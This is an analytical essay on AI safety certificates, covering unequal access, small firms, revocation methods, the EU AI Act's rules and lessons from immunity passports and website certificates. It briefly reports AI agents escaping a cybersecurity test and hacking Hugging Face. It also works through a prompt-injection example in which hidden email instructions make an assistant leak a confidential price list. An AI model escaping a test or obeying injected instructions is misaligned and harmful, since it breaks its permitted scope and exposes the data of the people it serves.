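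Companies sometimes delay releases without a certifier telling them to. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that nobody can take such a model back once it is public. No law required the delay, and OpenAI released its open-weight models that August. A company that delays voluntarily decides when it has tested enough, without needing an outside assessor to agree.

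## Whom does a certificate requirement shut out?

A certificate requirement is supposed to keep out dangerous people or products. It also keeps out safe people, and the makers of safe products, if they can't pay for the test or don't have the right papers. This was one of the main objections to immunity passports early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

In *Immunity passports*, Kofler and Baylis (2020) argued that the passports would worsen racial discrimination in North America and Europe, partly because access to tests would be unequal. A British company, hVIVO, hoped to sell antibody tests to employers for about £100 each, which is a lot for someone who has just lost a job. In Texas, the public sites that tested for active infection were disproportionately in mostly white neighbourhoods, and Kofler and Baylis expected antibody tests to be just as unevenly available. Tests were also scarce. Baylis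 told Medical Xpress (2020) that Canada, with 38 million people, expected to manage only a million antibody tests in two years.

Kofler and Baylis would have objected to immunity passports even if the tests were free. In the US, 30% of white people could work from home, compared with 20% of Black people and 16% of Latino people, so Black and Latino workers were more exposed to the virus. Some people thought these workers would benefit from the passports because more of them would be immune. Kofler and Baylis replied that employers might keep immune cleaners and hospital orderlies in risky jobs, which would make promotion harder. Even people with a passport could face discrimination, because police and border guards would choose whom to check.

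Survivors of yellow fever in nineteenth-century New Orleans were immune to it, and their neighbours called them "acclimated". According to BioEdge's *Should governments issue coronavirus ‘passports’?*, white people without proof of acclimation could not get jobs or bank credit, and fathers would not let their daughters marry them. Acclimated slaves were worth 25% more, and their owners got the extra money. Brown and colleagues cite the historian Kathryn Olivarius, who calls this kind of advantage "immunocapital". Rich white people were in the best position to profit from it.

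### When is different treatment fair?

Brown and colleagues accept that immunity passports could deepen inequality, but they don't think unequal treatment is always unfair. If a father has to miss a concert to look after his daughter, nobody thinks his friend should miss it too. Antibodies were evidence of how likely someone was to infect others or need a hospital bed, and governments already quarantined people on similar grounds. People who went back to work could also pay taxes and help those still at home. Brown and colleagues would make the tests free and use some of the gains to support people without passports.

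Gyngell and Savulescu (2021), in *Ethics of genomic passports*, make a related argument about people whose genes protect them from a disease. (Savulescu is also one of Brown's co-authors, so the two replies are not independent.) Kofler and Baylis had earlier objected to "any documentation that limits individual freedoms on the basis of biology". Gyngell and Savulescu reply that free movement is a human right, which a government may restrict only when a person endangers others, so a document showing that someone is harmless protects that right rather than limiting it. They say that confining harmless people just so that everyone is equally confined would be "levelling down", which makes some people worse off without helping anyone else.

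This is a good answer to the claim that unequal treatment is wrong in itself. But it works only if the certificate tracks risk and everyone who poses a low risk can get one.

The test in Brown and colleagues' British example would have given passports to many people who were not immune and denied them to 6% of the people who were, or about 161,000. The test was still informative, because more than 99% of the people who tested negative were not immune. But because half of the positive results were false, a government could not honestly tell a particular person who had tested negative that she was more dangerous than her neighbour with a passport.

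The reply also fails when access is unequal. If two people are equally immune and only one can afford the test, that person gets more freedom even though both pose the same risk. Gyngell and Savulescu agree that a scheme without fair access would be unethical. Free tests would not be enough to make genomic passports fair. In UK Biobank, a database that many geneticists use, 94% of participants describe themselves as white, so researchers could miss protective genes that are more common in other groups.

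A status can also outlast the emergency that justified it. The campaign group Privacy International warned in *The looming disaster of immunity passports and digital identity* that companies were offering permanent identity systems as the answer to a temporary problem. Fargnoli, Nehme and colleagues (2021) found similar fears when they interviewed 68 people in Geneva for *Acceptability of COVID-19 Certificates*, and one woman called the certificates "Pandora's box". Gyngell and Savulescu find it far-fetched that the passports would lead to lasting surveillance, and suggest making them voluntary and limiting how long anyone keeps the data. Privacy International has the stronger point about consent, because few people can refuse when their employer asks to see a certificate. An expiry date would be a better safeguard than making certificates voluntary.

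Kofler and Baylis go too far when they say that the risk of discrimination is reason enough to reject immunity passports. Lockdowns also hurt the poor most, so a lockdown with passports should be compared with a lockdown without them. If the tests had been free and accurate and the scheme had ended on time, much of the case against it would have disappeared, though the police could still have checked people selectively.

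### What carries over to AI?

It is easier to justify asking a company to prove that its product is safe than asking a shop worker to prove that she is healthy. A company has no human right to sell a chatbot, and if its product fails a test, it can usually fix the product and apply again. A person without antibodies could get them only by catching a dangerous virus.

A rule aimed at companies also affects their workers and customers, and it may exclude some companies for reasons unrelated to risk. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with AI certificates, so much of this section is inferred from how the schemes work.

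#### Small firms

An audit has fixed costs. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes AI certification as usually complex, costly and slow. A $60,000 audit would take 6% of a year's revenue from a company that makes $1 million and 0.006% from one that makes $1 billion. The larger company's audit would probably cost more, but hardly a thousand times more. If customers insist on the certificate, some small vendors will leave the market, leaving the rest with less competition. The burden grows if each state or country requires its own certificate. In 2025, 42 American states introduced bills on AI, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), although legislatures passed fewer than 10% of the bills that trackers followed.

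Examining AI systems closely can be expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the inquiry used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. Stan (2026) mentions this cost when discussing California's plan for independent verifiers in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

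That figure is not a typical price for a certificate. METR was reconstructing an attack by about 700 agents from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so much material that it had to give much of the analysis to other AI agents. It also had little reason to economise, since the credits were free. But the figure leaves out the investigators' time. The total works out to about $300 per transcript, though the credits paid for other work too. At that rate, an auditor who examined 50 transcripts from a small vendor's chatbot would spend about $15,000 on computing.

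Certification could also help small firms. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that careful companies pay a high upfront cost for safety work that customers and investors cannot see, so buyers discount everyone's claims and careful companies can't charge more. In a survey it cites, 73% of 56 venture-capital practitioners agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. A certificate may be worth more to a careful start-up than to a famous developer, which can partly rely on its name, provided that the start-up can afford one and careless companies can't easily get the same certificate.

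#### Developers of open-weight models

A certificate for a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers can require the developer to watch for abuse, ban dangerous customers and fix faults. The developer of an open-weight model can't do these things once people have downloaded it. If regulators write the rules with hosted models in mind, no open-weight model will qualify, however harmless.

By Brown and colleagues' standard, excluding an open-weight model for lack of control is fair when the lack of control makes the model more dangerous. It does for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because users can remove the safeguards. It hardly matters for a small model that identifies trees from photographs of their leaves. A better requirement would test what an open-weight model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further. Some models would still fail,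 but because of what they can do rather than for lack of control. Companies that build products on an open-weight model would be responsible for certifying those products.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. For example, a restriction could keep out researchers who would have found a model's faults. But the benefit of giving them access has to be weighed against what attackers could do with the same model, and the balance will differ from one model to another.

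#### Users with the wrong nationality or papers

A security researcher who has fled her country may have an expired passport and no way to renew it. She could fail the ID check for a verified access tier even though she is no more dangerous than a colleague with valid papers. Privacy International made the same objection to a proposed British immunity app, which reportedly required a smartphone and an identity document. Some people also avoid systems that could expose them to the state. In India, some people reportedly stopped seeking HIV treatment after the authorities linked it to the national biometric database.

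Nationality may help a little in predicting risk, but a ban based on it is very crude. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 applicants from one country plans to misuse a model, and 5 in 1,000 from another. A provider that bars everyone from the second country turns away 199 honest people for each dangerous one. Security rules may force the provider to do this, but it can't truthfully tell those 199 people that they individually pose a high risk.

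Workers can lose out even if they never apply for access themselves. A security company that needs staff with access to a restricted model may prefer job applicants who will easily pass the provider's checks. Anthropic's Red Team tier requires companies to declare that they do background checks, so someone could be denied a job because of an old, irrelevant conviction. Fargnoli and colleagues' interviewees had similar worries about employers, and one woman predicted that people would get false certificates once their jobs depended on having one. Some excluded AI users may likewise turn to resellers for access.

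### Certifying countries instead of companies

A requirement can also shut out whole countries. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and other jurisdictions rather than individual companies. It would check whether their regulation of AI met minimum international standards. National regulators would still deal with the companies, which would help protect trade secrets and allow a quick response to violations.

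Participating countries would restrict trade with uncertified jurisdictions. They would ban imports of goods from those jurisdictions if AI had played a part in the supply chain, and they could also stop exporting specialised chips there. Trager and colleagues draw on the example of the international bodies that regulate aviation and shipping and combat money laundering.

Trade sanctions often fail because each country wants to keep trading and leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that a country should have to enforce the restrictions to keep its own certificate. A government that quietly kept buying from an uncertified neighbour would risk losing access to the other markets.

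The import ban could prevent a company from moving to the country with the weakest rules. But it would also punish a careful company because its parliament had not passed a law. As more businesses use AI, the ban could affect ordinary goods. A furniture maker who designed a chair with a chatbot might lose her foreign customers, although the chair is no more dangerous than one designed by hand. Trager and colleagues focus on the most advanced models, and the ban would be easier to defend if it applied only to products that depend on them.

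The proposal does include measures to make joining easier. The organisation could monitor companies directly for countries that lack the staff, its board would include countries without leading AI developers, and it would share safe AI technology widely. These measures would help a poor country whose government wants to join, but not a company whose government refuses. If a few countries start the scheme and expand it later, which the proposal includes as an option, the founders will write the first rules and latecomers will have to accept them to keep trading.

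Assessing a whole country would be difficult too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security because governments often exempt them from their AI laws and don't publish the rules that apply instead. The proposal by Trager and colleagues avoids part of this problem by covering only civilian AI, but a regulator could still have excellent rules and nobody to enforce them. A government that wants the trade has a reason to settle for unenforced rules. Companies in uncertified countries would have a reason to ship their products through certified countries, a kind of certificate diversion.

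### Can remedies let honest applicants in without helping cheats?

High costs can lead honest applicants to commit fraud, as well as keep them out of the market. In the earlier model of cheating, an honest application costs $60,000 and succeeds 70% of the time, a false certificate costs $15,000, and the penalty is $500,000. If the certificate is worth only $80,000 to a small vendor, an honest application loses $4,000 on average. The vendor will therefore cheat if the chance of being caught is below about 11%, and otherwise stay out.

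The table shows how three remedies change this threshold. It assumes that they help only vendors with a sound product.

| Remedy | Small vendor with a sound product cheats if detection is below | Small vendor that cannot pass cheats if detection is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 11% |
| Subsidy cuts the cost of applying to $10,000 | 3% | 11% |
| Cheaper evidence cuts the cost to $20,000 | 5% | 11% |
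| Free appeal raises the chance of success to 90% | 9% | 11% |

**Subsidised testing** helps most in this example because cost was the main obstacle. It does not deter the vendor that cannot pass the tests, so the issuer still has to look for fraud. It could also attract frivolous applications, which a small fee would discourage. Paying auditors directly from a central fund, as in the Gujarat trial, might also make them more independent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that development banks could similarly help public health or education services in poorer countries adopt chips with built-in controls.

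**Alternative evidence** is most useful to people who are safe but lack a particular document. A university could vouch for the researcher with the expired passport. The US set a precedent in 2007 with its Validated End User programme, which lets approved organisations in certain countries, at first China, receive sensitive goods without a separate export licence for each item if they accept monitoring and limits on use. Countries could also accept one another's certificates. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes such recognition, joint investigations and ways to settle disputes when it rates countries' capacity for cross-border enforcement.

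If an issuer accepts alternative evidence, a cheat will choose whichever kind is easiest to fake, as some Germans did when they exchanged forged paper vaccination booklets for digital certificates. Suppose the issuer catches 15% of fakes of the ordinary evidence but only 8% of fakes of the alternative. A small vendor that cannot pass, and would have stayed out before, will now cheat. The alternative may be cheaper or more flexible, but it should be about as hard to fake as the ordinary evidence.

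Appeals help applicants whom the issuer rejected by mistake, and matter most to people who would otherwise lose their work. They have a smaller effect on fraud in the table because the vendor still has to pay for the application. An appeal should examine the evidence for an error rather than just repeat the test, since an unsafe system may pass by luck if it gets enough attempts. If appeals gave such a system even a 20% chance of passing, a vendor seeking a $1 million contract would gain $140,000 on average by applying, without forging anything. Some of the resulting certificates would be false positives.

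**Requirements scaled to risk** would exempt the leaf-identifying model or give it a short, cheap test. An exemption leaves no certificate to forge, and it lets assessors spend their time on more dangerous systems. But vendors would then have a reason to lie about the category. A company that sells software for ranking loan applicants could describe it as an office assistant, and nobody would test it. Regulators would need to check a random sample of the exempt products and penalise false descriptions as heavily as false certificates. The category should depend on what the system can do and where people use it rather than the company's size, because a company with five employees can build something dangerous.

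## How does anyone learn that a certificate has been withdrawn?

Suppose an issuer certifies a bank's chatbot in March and finds in June that its own staff ran the wrong test. The issuer can cancel the certificate in its records, but the vendor still has the signed file. The signature still matches, because it proves only who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. At first, the apps that checked EU COVID-19 certificates had the same weakness, because they checked the signature but not whether the issuer had withdrawn the certificate.

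An issuer that revokes a certificate, or cancels it before it expires, has to tell the relying parties. This is easy for a verified access tier, where the AI provider can close the account. It is harder when the relying party is a bank that has never been in contact with the issuer.

Most experience with this problem comes from website certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached a bank's real site and not an impostor's. Issuers address the problem with revocation lists, online status queries, short certificate lifetimes and public logs.

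### A published list

The oldest method works like this:

1. The issuer puts the serial numbers of all cancelled certificates on a list, then dates, signs and publishes it.
2. The relying party's software finds the list's address in the certificate and downloads the list.
3. The software checks the issuer's signature and the date of the list.
4. It looks for the certificate's serial number and rejects the certificate if the number is there.

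*Revocation* (Huston, 2026) examines a list of 1,562 cancelled certificates from Let's Encrypt, one of the largest issuers of website certificates. The list was dated 22 April 2026 and remained valid until 1 May, so a browser with a saved copy might miss a new cancellation for up to nine days.

A list protects privacy fairly well, because the issuer can't see which certificate somebody is checking. But Mozilla's older page *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* points out that lists can grow to several megabytes, which is a lot to download before showing a web page. Browser makers can avoid the wait by collecting the lists themselves and sending users a compressed version in advance, as Mozilla now does.

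### An online query

The relying party can instead send the issuer one certificate's serial number, and the issuer returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer is small but less current than it looks, because it usually comes from the issuer's latest list. One answer that Huston reproduces was valid for a week.

The issuer can also see from the queries which website each person is visiting. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives this as the main reason Let's Encrypt closed its query service in August 2025. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but it could have kept it by accident, or a government could have forced it to. The service also took a lot of work to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak.

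If a browser asks the issuer's server whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no answer, it can refuse to connect, which blocks honest sites whenever the server is down, or it can connect anyway, as many programs do. If it connects anyway, an attacker who controls the victim's connection can block the query and keep using a revoked certificate. Mozilla compares this to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". According to Huston, Chrome stopped making these queries in 2012.

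A website can avoid some of these problems by fetching a signed answer about whether its certificate has been revoked and sending it to visitors with the certificate. The issuer then learns nothing about the visitors. An attacker with a revoked certificate would leave the answer out, though, so the certificate also has to contain an instruction to reject it if the answer is missing.

### Short lifetimes

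An issuer can also give out certificates that last only days or weeks, and let the holder's software renew them automatically. To withdraw one, the issuer refuses to renew it. The relying party only has to check whether the certificate has expired.

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of website certificates from 398 days to 47. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 issuers voted in favour, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Five issuers abstained and none voted against. The table shows the schedule from Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, along with the average time left on a certificate when its issuer finds a fault. That average is half the certificate's lifetime, assuming the issuer finds the fault at a random moment.

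| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Average time left when the issuer finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

Some issuers are ahead of the schedule. DigiCert's *TLS SSL certificate validity* announces a limit of 99 days from 1 March 2027, two weeks early. Let's Encrypt already offers everyone certificates that last 160 hours, according to heise's *Let's Encrypt*, which would reduce the average in the last column to 80 hours.

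The CA/Browser Forum argues that a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue and becomes less reliable as it ages. Revocation works only if several parties act, and issuers sometimes miss the deadlines for revoking certificates they know are bad. Software enforces expiry dates far more reliably.

But a renewed certificate may rest on an old check. Under the same ballot, the period for which issuers may reuse evidence that an applicant controls a web address falls from 398 days to 10. Software can check control of an address in seconds, whereas a thorough test of an AI system may take weeks. An AI certificate renewed weekly would therefore usually mean only that the issuer had not withdrawn its approval, not that anyone had tested the system again.

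Short lifetimes also make holders depend on the issuer. If a certificate lasts seven days and the holder renews it every day, the issuer's computers can be down for six days before honest holders start to lose their certificates.

### A public log

Issuers of website certificates also record each one in a public log that nobody can secretly change. The log returns a signed receipt, which accompanies the certificate, and Chrome rejects certificates without one. A bank can watch the logs and report any certificate for its web address that it didn't request.

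A log helps people find false certificates, but the issuer still has to revoke them in some other way. It also makes a stolen signing key less useful, because the thief has to publish every forgery to get a receipt. A log of health certificates would have to contain fingerprints of the records rather than names.

| Method | How long can a withdrawn certificate keep working? | What does the issuer learn? | Main cost | What if the network fails? |
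|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | Until the relying party gets a new list, often days | Who downloads the list | Large downloads | The old list still works, but misses new cancellations |
| Online query | Until a saved answer expires, perhaps a week | Who checks which certificate, and when | Servers that answer every check | The relying party must refuse everyone or risk accepting a revoked certificate |
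| Short lifetime | Until it expires | Nothing about relying parties | Constant renewal | Checks still work, but holders eventually can't renew |
| Public log | Until someone notices it and the issuer revokes it | Nothing about relying parties | Running and watching the log | Receipts still work |

### Cleaning up after the false EU certificates

In autumn 2021, validly signed COVID-19 certificates for Adolf Hitler and SpongeBob appeared in the EU. According to Educated Guesswork, how a country could recover depended on what the attackers had taken.

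If they had only broken into a system that issued certificates, staff could shut it down and then look for the false certificates already in circulation. Their options depended on their records:

- With a copy of every certificate issued, they could compare the copies with vaccination records and cancel those that didn't match.
- With a list of the valid certificates and consecutive serial numbers, they could cancel every number missing from the list.
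- If they knew only when the break-in had happened, they could reject all certificates from those dates, including some honest ones.

The EU system apparently had no working way to cancel individual certificates at the time, so even a country with perfect records would have had to update the checking apps before it could cancel one.

A leaked signing key would have been much worse. Nobody could list all the forgeries, and rejecting certain dates would not help, because the thief could put any date on a forgery. The country would have to cancel the key, which would also invalidate every honest certificate signed with it. An official app could fetch a replacement automatically, but people with a printout would have to get a new one themselves.

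Educated Guesswork considers listing the honest certificates instead, so that apps could reject everything else. Poland has nearly 40 million people. If each had one certificate with a 16-byte fingerprint, the list would take up

40,000,000 × 16 bytes = 640 megabytes

Every checking app would need this list and regular updates, which the post calls impractical. A list of cancelled certificates is far smaller. With 182,000 entries, the number of fake passes French police had counted by December 2021, it would take up only about 3 megabytes.

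The app could also send the server the first 10 bits of a fingerprint and get back every fingerprint that starts with those bits. In the Polish example, this would be about 39,000 fingerprints, or 625 kilobytes. This would reveal to the server only that somebody was checking one of those 39,000 people. But a bouncer who checked 300 guests would download about 160 megabytes in one evening.

#### What the EU added

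The EU's 2021 law on Covid certificates already allowed countries to exchange lists of cancelled ones, and in March 2022 the EU adopted a system for doing so. Until then, a certificate that one country had cancelled could still pass in another. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/483* (2022) let countries upload 16-byte fingerprints of cancelled certificates in batches of up to 1,000, without names or reasons. A country could cancel only its own certificates. Agence Europe's *European system to identify fake EU Covid certificates* reports that other countries could download the lists daily and pass them to their checking apps, and that several countries already had national systems.

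Countries could choose whether to submit lists of withdrawn certificates. The European Commission reported in December 2022 that the rules for getting those lists from national servers to checking apps were not binding either. People with paper certificates might never hear that theirs had been withdrawn, because issuers did not always have their contact details.

The system also came late, with rules that applied from late April 2022, about six months after the false certificates appeared. By August no EU country required a certificate for travel within the EU, so there was little time to see whether the system worked. It could not have solved the problem of a leaked key, since a country can list only the false certificates it knows about.

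### Nikon's cameras

In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under C2PA, a standard for recording where an image came from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode. He first got the camera to sign a picture taken with an uncertified camera, and later an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

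Nikon suspended the service in September and revoked every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers lost their proof too, as they would if a signing key leaked. Nikon told them that the credentials on their existing images were no longer valid.

The pug image could still pass, because the available checking tools did not check for revoked certificates by default, although the code to do so existed. When Horshack forced a tool to check, his images correctly failed. Nikon could not fix this alone because other people maintained the tools, so Horshack asked the developers of one of them to change the default. A camera could also keep signing images until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which would remove the certificate.

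Nikon's service was still off almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

Similarly, an issuer of AI certificates might revoke a chatbot's certificate within an hour of an incident, but a bank's purchasing software might still accept it a year later because nobody had turned on revocation checking.

### Which model does the certificate cover?

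A certificate is useful only if the relying party can match it to the product they are dealing with. For an AI product, it should name the exact model version and the configuration: the vendor's instructions to the model, the tools it can use and the filters around it.

But a customer who uses a model through an API receives only text. The reply may include the model's name, but the provider chooses that name and can change the model behind it. A reseller can also swap in a cheaper model, as Okta reported of some Chinese relay stations. The customer could ask the same questions every week and watch for changes, but a model's answers vary anyway, and a small dangerous change might not affect the answers to those questions. Chan and colleagues say it is an open research question how anyone could verify that a certificate belongs to the agent they are dealing with.

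#### A fingerprint of the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. An issuer can compute a fingerprint of the weights it tested and put it in the certificate. Anyone with a copy of the weights can repeat the calculation, and if the result matches, their copy is almost certainly identical to the weights the issuer tested. This works well for open-weight models.

A mismatch is less informative because it doesn't show whether the change to the model was harmless. Changing a single number in the model produces a completely different fingerprint, and so does compressing the model to run on cheaper chips.

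It also leaves out the configuration. An issuer could fingerprint the instructions, tool list and filters as well, but then correcting even a typo in the instructions would require a new certificate. The issuer could reduce this burden by stating in advance which changes are allowed, but it would have to judge correctly which ones are harmless.

A matching file also doesn't prove that the provider is using it, since a company could show the auditor one set of weights and run another. An API customer can't compute the fingerprint, because the provider keeps the weights secret.

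#### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation is meant to show what a distant computer is running. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer and can report on the software they have loaded. A check would go roughly like this:

1. The customer sends the provider's server a random number.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loaded. That software has in turn checked the fingerprint of the weights.
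3. The processor signs the fingerprints together with the random number, which prevents the provider from reusing an old report.
4. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprints with those in the certificate.

If everything matches, the customer has good evidence that a real processor of that type has loaded the certified software and weights. The provider doesn't have to reveal the weights.

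The customer also needs proof that the answers come from that machine. Otherwise the provider could run the certified model on one server to pass the check and answer questions from another. A secure connection that ends inside the attested software can provide this proof. However, an agent may call tools on other computers, and the report does not cover those.

The method relies on the processor's manufacturer, whose design could have flaws. The provider also has physical access to its own servers, and anyone who extracted the secret key from a processor could sign false reports. The manufacturer would then have to revoke that key, and customers would again need a way to learn about the revocation. Attestation also can't show that the software is safe. If the test missed a danger in the model, attestation would still confirm that the server is running the certified model.

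### A proposal for revocable licences

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, January 2026) combines signed certificates, expiry, revocation and public logs for AI in a single proposal. It proposes licensing each use of an AI system in a particular place, much as regulators certify individual aircraft. A hospital would need a licence to use a model as a triage assistant, and a licence for the same model in a bank would not count.

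An assessor would score the system from 0 to 100 on risk (R), alignment with human goals and rules (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T). In the standard rule for high-risk uses, the system passes if

min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold for that country and use. A system that scored 90 on everything except control, where it scored 60, would fail a threshold of 70. This stops a developer from making up for a missing off switch with excellent records. As written, though, the formula has a slip. Saparning defines R as the probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system would get a higher score and pass more easily. Presumably a high score is supposed to mean low risk.

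The certificate would contain the permitted use, any conditions, an expiry date and a fingerprint of the audit file. The issuer could revoke it after a serious incident, if the evidence turned out to be wrong, if the system changed beyond its approved scope or if regulators raised the threshold. It would publish revocations in public logs and through an API, where hospitals and insurers could look them up. (The next section covers who should make this decision.)

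The proposal rightly ties permission to a use and includes a way to publish revocations from the start. It also gives insurers a reason to check for revocations, because an insurer that covers only licensed systems would want to know about one before paying a claim. Nikon's case, by contrast, shows what can happen when nobody in particular is responsible for checking.

However, Saparning overstates what fingerprints can do. According to a table in the paper, a mismatch would expose fake audits, but a mismatch reveals only changes made after the fingerprint was computed. A report that was false when the auditor signed it will match its fingerprint as long as nobody changes it. Fingerprints would not have helped with the Delve reports, which real audit firms had signed.

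The certificate is also only weakly tied to the running system. Its fingerprint covers the audit file, which describes the deployment, but Saparning does not list the model's weights among the file's contents or explain how a hospital could tell that the vendor had swapped the model. Adding hardware attestation and a fingerprint of the weights would help, within the limits above.

Saparning also states that a system that drifted out of compliance would "automatically" lose its legal and economic ability to operate. But nothing in the design switches off a server, so somebody has to notice the drift, revoke the certificate and refuse to deal with the holder. To learn of the revocation, a hospital would have to check the log or the API. The certificate would supposedly include its revocation status, but a signed file can't update itself.

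The paper reports no trial, and it leaves open what the hospital should do if it can't reach the log. Shutting down triage software because of a network fault could harm patients, but ignoring the fault would let a revoked system keep working. A seven-day certificate with daily renewal might be a reasonable compromise. The software could keep running during a short outage, and a revoked system would stop within a week, provided the hospital's software checked the expiry date.

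## Who should withdraw an AI safety certificate, and what happens next?

Somebody must first decide to withdraw a certificate, since revocation lists and short-lived certificates only communicate that decision. Customers who depend on the product also need something to use afterwards.

A certificate can become invalid or doubtful in four ways. It *expires* on a date the issuer set in advance, even if nobody has found anything wrong. The issuer can *suspend* it while investigating a doubt, and restore it later. The issuer can *withdraw* it permanently. A regulator can withdraw the *issuer's authority*, which stops the issuer from granting new certificates and raises doubts about the ones it has already granted.

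A suspension can last more than a year. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after its second crash, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, once Boeing had changed the software.

### What should prompt a review?

Expiry dates catch problems that nobody was looking for. Between those dates, an issuer needs a list of events that reopen the question.

| What has happened | What the reviewer needs to find out | Sensible first step |
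|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Which results the false evidence affected, and whether other certificates rest on it | Suspend the certificate |
| A serious incident | Whether the certified system caused it, and whether it could happen again | Suspend it, or restrict the use involved |
| New test results | Whether others can repeat them, and whether they matter in the certified use | Retest, with restrictions if the danger is serious |
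| Changed weights | Whether the model behaves differently | Treat the new version as uncertified until someone tests it |
| New tools or permissions | How much damage the old mistakes could now do | Limit the certificate to the old configuration |

The last of these is easy to miss because the model may not have changed. Suppose a company buys a certified email assistant that reads incoming mail and drafts replies, which an employee checks before sending. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, telling the assistant to attach a confidential price list to its reply. If attackers send 1,000 such emails a month, the assistant follows the instructions in 2% of them, and employees notice 95% of the bad drafts, then an average of one price list gets out each month.

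The vendor then lets the assistant send replies by itself. The weights haven't changed, so their fingerprint still matches the certificate, and the assistant still obeys 2% of the hidden instructions. But now 20 price lists leak every month. The original test was accurate, but it measured a system that included an employee. The vendor needs a new certificate for the version that sends replies itself, though the old one can stay valid for customers who keep the assistant in draft mode.

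### Who should decide?

The issuer has the test results and can act quickly. But to withdraw a certificate, it has to admit that it may have made a mistake and risk losing a paying client, which may be why TRUSTe revoked so few of its seals. A government regulator doesn't depend on clients' fees, but it may know less about the system and may have political reasons to act or to do nothing.

It helps to require less evidence to suspend a certificate than to withdraw it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a reported flaw in a bank's chatbot is real, and a real flaw would cost customers $200,000 a day. Leaving the chatbot running then costs customers $20,000 a day on average. If the bank can staff its phones instead for $5,000 a day, the issuer should suspend the certificate before investigating, though a 10% chance would be too low to justify withdrawing it permanently.

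The issuer could therefore be allowed to suspend a certificate, with a short deadline for confirming or lifting the suspension. Someone else should hear appeals. A regulator should be able to step in when the issuer does nothing, and must step in when the issuer is under suspicion.

### The EU's rules

Under the EU AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI covered by EU product laws and four years for the uses in Annex III, such as biometrics, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* page. After a reassessment, the notified body can extend the certificate by up to the same period, and it can do this more than once. Four years is a long time in AI. A four-year certificate granted when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 could have remained valid until November 2026.

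If a system no longer meets the Act's requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem. It can first give the provider a deadline to fix the system. It must give reasons for its decision, and the provider must be able to appeal.

The notified body must also tell the national authority when it refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws a certificate, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 45*. Under the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, it must tell the other notified bodies too. This makes it harder for a provider that loses its certificate to get another from a body unaware of the problem. But neither duty covers customers, so a company using the system might hear about the withdrawal only from its vendor.

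In most Annex III areas, providers assess their own systems, so there is no such certificate to withdraw. National market surveillance authorities have to deal with those systems, and can order a provider to fix a system or take it off the market.

#### When the issuer loses its authority

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36* covers notified bodies that stop meeting their own requirements or neglect their duties. The national authority investigates, hears the body's side, and restricts, suspends or withdraws its designation depending on how serious the failure is. The body then has 10 days to inform the providers it certified. If a member state fails to act against a bad notified body, the European Commission can do so itself, according to *Article 37, EU AI Act*.

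The authority has three months to report on how the change affects existing certificates, and must make the body suspend or withdraw any that it unduly issued. If the designation is withdrawn, the other certificates can stay valid for nine months if the authority in the provider's country confirms that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body takes responsibility for them and finishes its own assessment within 12 months. That national authority can extend the nine months in steps of three months, up to 12 months in total.

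This protects honest providers from losing their certificates overnight, but it depends on having enough assessors. Suppose a body loses its designation while 60 of its certificates are outstanding, and its replacement can assess three systems a month. After a year the replacement will have assessed 36, and the other 24 will miss the deadline although nobody has found anything wrong with them.

Sorting sound certificates from unsound ones may be just as hard. If an auditor had signed hundreds of nearly identical reports, as Delve's accusers allege, the authority would have to check more than the reports to find out which clients had earned their certificates. Nobody has tested these rules on high-risk AI, because the requirements they enforce do not apply yet.

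### Approval before release, as with aircraft and medicines

In 1937 an American company put a common drug into liquid form and tested its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The company had dissolved the drug in a toxic chemical used in antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the medicine, but more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that let the agency recall products and required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

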